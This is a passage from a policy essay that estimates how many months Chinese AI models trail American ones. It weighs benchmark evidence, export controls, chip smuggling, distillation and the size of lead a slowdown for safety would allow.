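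Epoch AI measures the gap in months by taking the best Chinese model so far on each day and working out how long ago the best American model was last at that level, counting scores within one point as equal. For example, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, and it scored 151.6. The best American models had been at about 150 until November 18, 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. On April 23, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew from about six points to almost eight. The gap in months stayed at five because Kimi K2.6 still matched the best American models of mid-November.

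Gaps measured this way have averaged seven months since 2023 and ranged from four to 14 months. The longest ran from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, to May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed it. The gap grows by a day every day until a Chinese model surpasses the American one, so the United States was more than a year ahead for only about the last two of those 14 months. In December 2025 the gap was back up to about eight months, because no Chinese model had yet surpassed o3, which OpenAI had released in April.

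### Open-weight models

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the best American ones are closed, so the gap between open and closed models is a second way to estimate China's position. Epoch AI found that open models trailed by an average of three months, or about seven points, between January 2023 and October 2025. For January to May 2026, it found an average gap of four months, or eight points.

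The three-month figure is not a good estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models, because the best open models in those years were often not Chinese. In July 2024, for example, Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 128 and Alibaba's Qwen2 scored about 125. By 2026 the best open models were Chinese, so the four-month figure is more relevant.

That figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch AI resamples them at random many times and recalculates the index each time. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of these trials, even if it is probably still worse. If the open model's best estimate had to be higher, the average gap would be six months, close to the seven-month average for Chinese models since 2023.

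### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months or eight

In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results suggested the model was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI (2026) found it about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields. These are some of the scores, in percent:

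| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| GPQA Diamond | Natural sciences | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71 | 46 | 32 |

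DeepSeek's model beats Opus 4.6 in mathematics and nearly matches it in science. It does much worse on two tests whose questions are not public, PortBench, which CAISI built, and a version of ARC-AGI-2. Developers can't prepare a model for questions they have never seen, so these tests are better evidence of general ability.

CAISI also used item response theory to combine the scores. On its scale, a 200-point gain triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are roughly 12 times as high.

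Both sides had an interest in the result, since DeepSeek was rating its own product and a US agency was rating a Chinese competitor's. CAISI's figure is still more convincing, because the agency chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. But the figure weights five fields equally, so cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek is weak, count as much as the other fields despite having only one benchmark each out of nine. The gap would be much smaller if science and mathematics had most of the weight.

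### Kimi K3 in July 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier at attacking computer systems, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as a Claude model released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier.

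UK AISI warned that this might not last. In April, two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had ever measured, and nobody knew whether open models would soon do the same.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on July 16, was an early test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the leading American models. One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. The American models achieved the most serious result, making the target run any code the attacker likes, for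 an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

The testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, and they think it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

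The comparison has limits. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, which customers can't do. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating also comes from ExploitBench alone. But Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, which scored 24 percent and reached step 11, so Chinese models had improved considerably within weeks.

Outside cybersecurity, Kimi K3 did far better. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01. Those three models had all come out within the previous seven weeks. Kimi K3 ranked first at building attractive web pages, and it matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Such code makes AI research experiments faster and cheaper.

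Results like these explain why analysts were talking about a gap of "weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). But 24 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks tested vision or agents, and none tested cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

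Scaling01 compared the Chinese model Kimi K3 with older American models on two indexes. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of that index, and Kimi K3 is good at both. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch index, which covers a wider range of abilities, though its score there was an early estimate. If both countries' trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the first index in late 2027 but never on the second.

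### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks, and developers make it worse by tuning their models to public tests. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because of this tuning, so its four-month average may be too low. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, may be an example. It scored 6.5 points higher on the Epoch index than DeepSeek V3.1, released less than three months earlier, but in its own tests CAISI found only a modest improvement.

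Comparing only released models can understate the American lead. Scaling01 thought Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models while it was unclear what the law would let them release. American labs also seem to test their models for longer than Chinese labs before releasing them, which could make the real gap about a month longer.

The length of a lead depends on the starting date, and even a single model can have several reasonable ones. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. The company announced it on April 7, and the public got a similar model, Fable 5, in early June. Scaling01 expected Moonshot to reach Mythos Preview's level around December 23, which would make the lead ten months counting from February, eight and a half from April, or six and a half from June. The June date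 matters more for customers, but the February date matters most for AI research, because Anthropic's staff could use the model in their own work from then on.

Most published figures also measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now, but a lead depends on how long China will take to catch up. The two are equal only if both sides keep progressing at the same speed. After a big American advance, the lead can be much longer than the published gap. Kimi K3 was about five months behind by the usual method, but scaling01's central estimates were that Chinese labs would match Mythos Preview 8.6 to 8.8 months after its announcement, with a range of about 6.6 to 12.5 months. Only the very top of that range reaches the 12 months that Anthropic wants.

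Some analysts give the gap as a percentage, which is even less useful for measuring it in time. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the year before, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The percentage depends heavily on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 3 percent behind GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest and 42 percent behind on ARC-AGI-2. When both countries' models get nearly everything right, the percentage shrinks even if one country's models are still much more capable.

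### Estimates from the fall of 2026

The newest figures differ as much as the older ones. In September, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, covered a report by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. On October 9, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect. Dan Wang's estimate from the same month was six to nine months.

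On December 4, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newest model had matched a closed American model within 93 days. That is very fast, but the American model was not necessarily the best one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3 had ranked third on that index in July, so the American labs have probably pulled away again since. Scaling01 had predicted in July that nobody would be talking about China catching up once OpenAI and Anthropic released their next generation.

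Cyber tests may become less useful for measuring the gap. Moonshot deliberately limited the cyberattack abilities of the Kimi model it launched in October, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). If such a model does badly on a test like ExploitBench, the result may reflect Moonshot's caution as much as a lack of skill.

### Months, but not weeks

The critics are right that China usually catches up within months. Most broad measurements put the gap at four to nine months, and the lower figures tend to come from methods that favor China. Claims that the gap is only weeks rely on benchmarks on which Chinese models do unusually well.

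The gap between American and Chinese AI has not closed. The German broadcaster DW describes China as having gone from up to five years behind to just a few months behind. Most of that change came early, and since a Chinese model passed GPT-4 in 2024, the gap has risen and fallen without shrinking steadily. Chinese labs have kept pace with a fast-moving frontier but have not overtaken it on any broad measure. American labs have not pulled far ahead, despite having far more chips.

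The American lead also depends on very few companies. According to scaling01, Google had already fallen behind the Chinese labs on the Artificial Analysis index in July, while OpenAI and Anthropic were well ahead of Google. If those two slowed and no other American company took their place, the national lead could disappear sooner than one would expect from the averages.

The United States has been more than a year ahead only briefly, in the spring of 2024, and nothing since suggests that a lead of 12 to 24 months would arise by itself. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that Washington would first have to close the loopholes in its controls. But any plan to use a two-year lead to work on safety depends on a larger lead than the United States has had at any point since 2023.

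These figures also come from a period when American labs were mostly running at full speed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that people who want to slow down should ask what the gap would be if American labs slowed down. Labs that rely on American work might slow down too, so the past gap may be a poor guide to how long a slower leader would stay ahead.

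The United States had a much longer lead in nuclear weapons, and some of the people in charge of them overestimated how long it would last. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with such weapons until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, thought the Soviets might need 20 years. In July 1949, a month before the Soviet test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime research for the government, were much closer when they warned in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. Soviet spies helped shorten the lead, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design. The United States still had many more bombs for years afterward, much as it now has more chips than China.

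## Whether export controls can widen the lead

Anthropic believes the United States could hold a lead of 12 to 24 months, mainly by keeping American chips away from Chinese labs. The country has never held a lead that large for long. The US government has been trying to keep those chips from Chinese labs since October 2022, and Chinese models are still only months behind. Either chips matter less than Anthropic thinks, or Chinese labs have had more of them than the government intended.

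### How a chip shortage slows a lab

A lab with too few chips has to train smaller models. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), reports that the compute used to train a frontier model has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018. A lab that can't keep up with that growth ends up training models the size of those its rivals trained a year earlier.

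The shortage also slows the search for better methods, because researchers need chips to run experiments. Serving customers takes chips too, so a lab that is short of them can either take chips from its researchers or turn customers away and lose revenue that could have bought more. As AI systems do more of the research, a lab with fewer chips can also run fewer of these systems. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast. The speedup is smaller than the increase in compute because researchers, whether human or AI, can't split every problem into parts that can be worked on at the same time.

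The growth rate gives a rough way to convert chips into months. Suppose two labs spend the same share of their compute on training and both grow by 4.2 times a year. If the leader has r times as much compute, the follower reaches any given size of training run later by

lag in years = ln r / ln 4.2.

A ninefold advantage in compute then gives a lead of about 18 months. But individual labs build the best models, and Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. That gives a lead of about ten months, not far above the four to nine months that most tests of actual models show. This helps explain how a country can have a huge lead in chips but only a small lead in models.

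By the same formula, Anthropic's 12 months would require a ratio of about four to one between the leading labs, and 24 months would require about 18 to one. The formula probably overstates the controls' effect, since it ignores published methods and everything else a follower gets without its own chips. A constant ratio also gives only a constant lead, so to widen the lead, the controls have to make Chinese labs' compute grow more slowly than American labs'.

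### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, a model from 2020, and restricted sales of chipmaking equipment. The first Trump administration had already worked with the Netherlands to keep the most advanced lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, out of China. Nvidia responded to the 2022 rules by designing slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers, and a year later the government changed the limits to cover those too. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that keeps an AI chip supplied with data.

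The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled some model weights. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the current rules.

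In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weakened chip Nvidia had made for China, and in August it allowed them again. In September the Chinese government banned its companies from buying Nvidia products. In December Trump approved sales to China of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power.

Under the rule that put this decision into effect, published in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15, officials review each license application case by case instead of presuming they will refuse it. Exporters have to show that the sales will not make American customers wait longer for chips. They can send China at most half as many of a given chip as they have sold to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory has to test the chips first. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS,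 puts the cap at 890,000 chips. That many H200s would have roughly as much processing power as all the AI chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

The latest change, in November 2026, dealt with the chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Since November 19, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if it knows the center will provide "significant" compute to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold equals about 760 H200s, and data centers that operate as one count as a single center. Centers that already serve such customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

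The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. Most buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

The announcement by BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export office, credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. This unusual credit may reflect a dispute within the administration. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that earlier that month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had favored selling China some chips.

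As of early December 2026, Chinese companies cannot buy Nvidia's best chips. They can apparently still buy H200s with a US license, since Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes does not include the H200 policy. They can rent large blocks of advanced chips abroad only from licensed data centers. The law now restricts renting more than it ever has, though it is more permissive about sales than it was in 2023.

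### How large the compute lead is

Published estimates of the American advantage over China in AI compute or chips range from three to one to almost fifty to one, mostly because they measure different things. Parrack's figure of about nine to one compares all the AI compute available to each country in October 2026. Anthropic cites a study's projection of roughly 11 to one, which assumes that Washington tightens export controls further. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts chips and estimates 14.3 million in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025. That is a threefold advantage, but the chips in the United States are better on average, so the gap in compute is wider.

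The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected an American advantage, counting chips made in 2026 alone, of 21 to 49 times if nobody sold or smuggled chips to China, and of 1.2 to 6.7 times if Nvidia could sell H200s there without limit. These ranges are wide but don't overlap, so the decision about H200s could matter more than all the uncertainty about Chinese factories.

Those factories produce very little by comparison. McGuire calculated that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. He assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in the first year and four million in the second, twice his central estimate. With the central estimate, the figures would be under 3 percent in 2026 and 1 percent in 2027.

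Epoch AI reached a similar result in 2026 by estimating how much memory Huawei could get. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips that year, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's output equals about 23 million H100s, so Huawei would produce just under 4 percent as much computing power, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's range.

Export controls have restricted China's production of AI chips more effectively than its access to them. Nvidia outproduces Huawei by about 25 to one, but the United States has only about nine times China's compute. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, but much of the difference between these ratios comes from American chips that Chinese companies bought, rented or smuggled.

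### What Chinese executives report

Chinese AI companies mostly agree that they are short of chips. DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, including in the technical paper for a model it released in December 2025, as McGuire notes. Anthropic reports that executives at other leading labs worry about falling further behind for the same reason. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company said that supplying it with restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect, and dismissed the idea that imports would hold back China's own chip industry.

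These executives want to buy more chips, so they have a reason to stress the shortage. But they are also contradicting Chinese officials and state media, who Anthropic says are the main voices calling the controls futile. Even Xi Jinping has told China's leaders to "face up to the gap" in core technologies, as Chhabra pointed out to the Senate in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025).

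It is less clear how much of the shortage comes from the controls. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also attributes it to limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The four biggest American cloud companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. If capital limits Chinese companies more than the controls do, tightening or loosening the controls makes less difference.

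McGuire thinks the low spending is a result of the controls, which leave Chinese cloud companies with few chips to buy. He is probably right about the largest companies, since a company that turns to smugglers for chips evidently has money to spend on them.

### Smuggling, renting and copying

Smuggling is the best-measured leak in the export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

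In a single case, prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, according to Anthropic. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis has counted restricted Nvidia chips in China that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, enough to run roughly a million H100s. That number falls within Epoch AI's range.

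China's own chips have also depended on gaps in the export controls. McGuire writes that in 2023 and 2024 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, illicitly made nearly three million processor dies for Huawei's AI chips. Epoch AI found that Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained memory from South Korea, and expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026.

Renting may have been as important as smuggling. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be adding more than 60 percent to China's compute. Anthropic, citing the *Financial Times*, notes that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia. The White House said that Moonshot AI had trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand. The legality of such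 arrangements is disputed. Morrison Foerster calls the government's view of earlier remote-access deals, set out in the November rule, "contestable".

Distillation needs far fewer chips. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange some 16 million messages with its Claude models. OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, an interview from July 2026, McGuire says that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude. This suggests that Moonshot trained it on Claude's outputs, though a model can also learn to do this from text on the open internet.

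McGuire doubts that the United States can stop distillation completely, but points out that it replaces only part of the training process. A lab still needs chips for the rest, and for running the finished model. Anthropic also thinks that a lab below some minimum of compute can't distill effectively. If so, chip controls would also make distillation less useful, but nobody has shown where that minimum lies. There is also no way to convert 16 million exchanges into months of lead.

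The effects of the other two leaks, smuggling and rented compute, can be estimated roughly. If a third of China's compute came from smugglers, then by the formula above China would be three to four months further behind without it. Losing the rented compute that King describes would add about another four months. Together with the present gap of four to nine months, that makes about 11 to 16 months, which reaches the lower part of Anthropic's range but not the upper. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes perfect enforcement, and because chips already smuggled in will keep working for years.

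### The case against the controls

Opponents such as Jensen Huang argue that the controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei, and Huawei's sales are growing. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026). Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, confirmed that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen to zero.

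*Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, cites China's own ban on Nvidia products as evidence that Beijing prefers Chinese chips even when they are worse. It argues that the American ban therefore "had been achieving exactly what China wanted". McGuire thinks the Chinese ban was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips than the H20. The approval of the H200 three months later is consistent with his view, but Nvidia's disappearance from the Chinese market fits ITIF's better.

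Strong demand helps Huawei only if it can make the chips, and the controls on equipment and memory limit its production more than the ban on selling finished chips does. SMIC, which manufactures for Huawei, can't buy ASML's most advanced machines. Epoch AI expects SMIC to fit about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same chip area until 2030. Huawei's newest chip has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's four-year-old H100. Its dies are smaller than its predecessor's, probably because smaller dies are less likely to come out defective.

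Memory limits Huawei even more for now. If it had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if smugglers brought in ten times as much memory as Chinese companies make, Huawei's output in 2028 would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. As Anthropic points out, Beijing was funding a domestic chip industry years before the controls, so Huawei would have had state support anyway. The controls have probably brought Huawei extra customers, but they have also kept it from serving most of them well.

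Over the longer term, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories expand, though Nvidia will also get more computing power out of each unit of memory. Huawei plans to start stacking layers of transistors in 2030, which could partly make up for SMIC's older machines. These changes are compatible with a strategy that needs a wide lead for only a few years, but not with one that aims at permanent superiority.

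A second objection is that a shortage of chips pushes Chinese labs to use them more efficiently. DeepSeek's R1 made this argument popular in January 2025. In May, RAND predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year, and they came close but fell short. Anthropic replies that a better algorithm makes each chip more useful, so a lab with more chips gains more from the same discovery. This is persuasive when Chinese labs publish their methods, as DeepSeek often has, but less so if they keep their best ideas secret. Anthropic itself thinks Chinese labs are moving away from open source.

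The controls also antagonize governments whose help the United States may need, though they can work without those governments' approval. The Commerce Department announced the November rule days before Trump was due to meet Xi, and Chinese officials can hardly treat a safety proposal as separate from a policy meant to keep their country behind. The rule also imposes license requirements on Singapore, one of the first members of the American-led Pax Silica group. Data centers there are easier to inspect if Singapore's government helps.

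The most direct objection is that the lead hasn't widened. Even McGuire, one of the controls' strongest defenders, said in July that China was "not falling further behind". He put the gap at six to eight months.

### Delays, leaks and a possible test

Defenders of the controls answer that nobody has yet tried them properly. The controls formally began in 2022, but Chinese companies could buy weakened but useful Nvidia chips for much of the period since then, and chips last for years. Huawei was still using Taiwanese dies and Korean memory in 2025, and renting chips abroad needed no license until last month. Defenders therefore expect the shortage to become severe only from about 2027. Chhabra adds that the controls should be judged against how close China would be if they had never existed.

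Most of this is true. China would almost certainly have more compute today if Nvidia had been free to sell its best chips there, and how more chips lead to better models is well understood. But the argument is hard to test, because defenders can credit the controls if the gap grows and blame delay, leaks or weak enforcement if it doesn't. Delay is also a problem for people who want to use the lead to work on safety, because a shortage that starts in 2027 would cover only part of the period that Amodei considers critical.

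The November rule makes a fairer test possible, and there are early signs that it is having an effect. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. SemiAnalysis also thinks Chinese labs may respond by training their models at home and using foreign data centers to serve customers. Their training runs would then depend on Huawei, any H200s that Washington lets them buy, and smuggled chips.

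If defenders of the controls are right, Chinese models that begin training after February 2027 should fall further behind, and the difference should show by early 2028. The gap alone would be a poor measure of the controls' effect, because it could also widen if AI speeds up research at American labs, or narrow if those labs slow down for safety. It would be better to track how fast Chinese models improve on a broad set of tests, including private ones, and find out which chips their developers used. If Chinese labs kept up their present pace on Chinese chips alone, the controls would have failed at their main purpose. If the labs slowed down while distillation continued, chips would be the most likely cause.

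A crackdown on distillation at the same time would make it harder to tell which policy had affected the lead. That matters for deciding what to enforce, but less for deciding whether to rely on a lead. If Chinese models were still four to nine months behind in mid-2028, after more than a year of strict enforcement and after Huawei had used up its foreign parts, it would be hard to keep planning for a lead of 12 to 24 months.

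## How much slowing down a given lead allows

We may not know until 2028 whether stricter controls lengthen the American lead, but decisions about slowing down have to be made before then. The average gap since 2023, about seven months, is a reasonable starting estimate. The calculations below are illustrative and rest on simple assumptions, but they show which facts matter most.

### If China needs no help

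We can measure progress in months of full-speed American development, so a leader at full speed gains one month of progress every month. The leader starts seven months ahead, and the follower moves at full speed whatever the leader does.

If a leader with a seven-month lead works at half speed for a year, it makes six months of progress while the follower makes twelve, and the lead falls to one month. At three-quarter speed, the leader makes nine months of progress and keeps a four-month lead. A complete stop of 60 to 90 days leaves a lead of four to five months. Amodei's proposed wait between models is also 60 to 90 days, but it should use up less of the lead because it isn't a complete stop.

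Against this follower, the leader can delay a dangerous level of AI by seven months in total before China gets there first. Any delay shortens the lead, and returning to full speed doesn't restore it because both sides then advance at the same rate.

### If China copies

Chinese labs owe part of their progress to American ones, through distillation, theft and published research. The further behind they are, the more there is to copy. A simple way to write this is

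follower's speed = a + kG,

where a is the speed the follower can manage on its own, G is the gap in months and k is the rate of copying. If the leader moves at speed v, the gap changes each month by v − a − kG, and it settles at

G = (v − a)/k.

Suppose the follower could move at half of full speed by itself, so a is 0.5. If the leader moves at full speed (v = 1), the gap stays at seven months when k is 1/14. Each month, the follower makes half a month's progress on its own and gains another half month by copying a fourteenth of the seven-month gap.

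When the leader slows to half speed, the gap begins to close, but the follower then slows down too because it has less left to copy. After a year, about three months of lead remain, instead of the one month that would remain if the follower had kept its pace. If the leader slows only to three-quarter speed, about five months remain after a year, and the gap would never fall below three and a half months.

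| What the leader does | Lead left if the follower needs no help | Lead left if the follower copies |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed for a year | 7 months | 7 months |
| Three-quarter speed for a year | 4 months | 5 months |
| Half speed for a year | 1 month | 3 months |
| Complete stop for three months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Complete stop for a year | 5 months behind | 1 month behind |

A follower that relies on copying can catch up, but it can overtake only a leader that moves more slowly than the follower could alone. If the leader stops completely, this follower needs almost ten months to catch up, compared with seven for one that doesn't rely on copying, and after that it advances at only half speed. The leader can also regain part of a lead it has used up. If it returned to full speed with a three-month lead left, it would have a lead of a little over five months a year later.

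A short pause uses up about as much of the lead whether or not rivals copy the leader, because copying slows only after the gap has shrunk. Copying matters much more in a slowdown that lasts a year or longer.

Policy can change both a and k. Chip controls lower a, because a lab with fewer chips makes less progress of its own. Protection against theft and distillation lowers k. If controls reduced a from 0.5 to 0.3, a year at half speed would leave the leader about four and a half months ahead instead of three. Halving k would have almost exactly the same effect. With k halved and the leader at full speed, the gap would eventually reach 14 months, which is within the range Anthropic hopes for, but after two years it would still be only about 11 months.

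Nobody can work out a and k from the gap alone. A steady seven-month gap is equally consistent with a follower that could manage 90 percent of full speed alone and copies little, and with one that could manage 20 percent alone and copies a great deal. If the leader worked at half speed for a year, the first follower would end up about a month and a half behind, and the second almost four months behind.

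### Would slowing America slow China?

The newsletter essay *America First* takes the copying argument furthest and suggests that the United States might slow AI worldwide without a treaty. It points out a tension between the common claims that China would overtake a slower America and that Chinese labs get ahead by copying from American models.

The essay presents this as speculation. It acknowledges that Chinese labs pioneered several techniques that American labs now use, and it recommends measuring how much of each new foreign model's ability derives from public American models. It also suggests that American labs could slow their releases while continuing internal research at nearly full speed. Followers would then have less to copy, but this would do little for safety if the most dangerous models are the unreleased ones.

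Tilmanr and Schaeffer similarly divide Chinese capabilities into those built from domestic chips, talent and data, and those that come from the United States. In the second group they list smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, researchers who return to China, training environments bought from American suppliers, and help from American models in the research itself. They pay most attention to distillation because it may matter a lot and looks fixable. Smuggled chips fit poorly in the second group because they keep working however slowly American labs move, so in the equation they raise a rather than k.

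AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the raw American lead is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because so much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. In the equation above, a follower seven months behind takes a year to catch up with a stopped leader if a is about 0.3. That is a low figure for labs whose researchers Anthropic calls world-class. With less to copy, Chinese labs would presumably also put more of their chips and people into their own research.

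Copying can also happen all at once, through the kind of theft that Aschenbrenner feared. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) notes that a security startup broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employee accounts, and a government's hackers are more capable than a startup. The equation treats copying as a steady flow, so it understates this danger.

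Harjas concludes that American labs should not push the frontier until they can keep their secrets. AI Futures Project makes the milder claim that slowing down while improving security as fast as possible might give the United States a larger lead by the time AI exceeds human ability. I find it hard to see how anyone could defend building the most valuable thing to steal before securing it.

### Paying for caution with chips

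Parrack makes the most direct case that the United States can slow down without harming its national security. He assumes that pacing is good for safety. His argument depends on the ninefold American advantage in compute.

Parrack estimates that a leading American lab's 3.5-fold compute advantage makes its research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese lab's. This fits the rule of thumb that research speed grows with roughly the square root of compute, so four times the compute doubles the speed. On this rule, the American lab could match the Chinese lab's research speed with less than a third of its own compute. It could also spend twice as much compute on research as the Chinese lab, which Parrack expects would still increase its lead, and have more than 40 percent of its compute left for safety and security.

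Copying reduces how much an American lab can slow down. If Chinese research is 1.9 times slower, a is about 0.53, close to the value in the illustration. An American lab that only matched Chinese research speed would work at about half speed, and its lead would shrink from seven months to about three in a year. With twice the Chinese lab's compute, it would work at about three-quarter speed, but its lead would still fall toward three and a half months because the Chinese lab would keep copying. Parrack's proposal increases the lead only if the United States also stops most of the leaks.

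The other half of his argument, that the United States could run nine times as many AI workers, doesn't depend on research speed. He thinks that would be enough to put several AI defenders against every AI attacker, and the ratio of American to Chinese workers could even rise. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If China spent half its compute on research and the United States matched that amount, China would have half a unit left for everything else and the United States would have 8.5, or 17 times as much. The ratio would be a little lower if several American labs each matched the Chinese effort separately.

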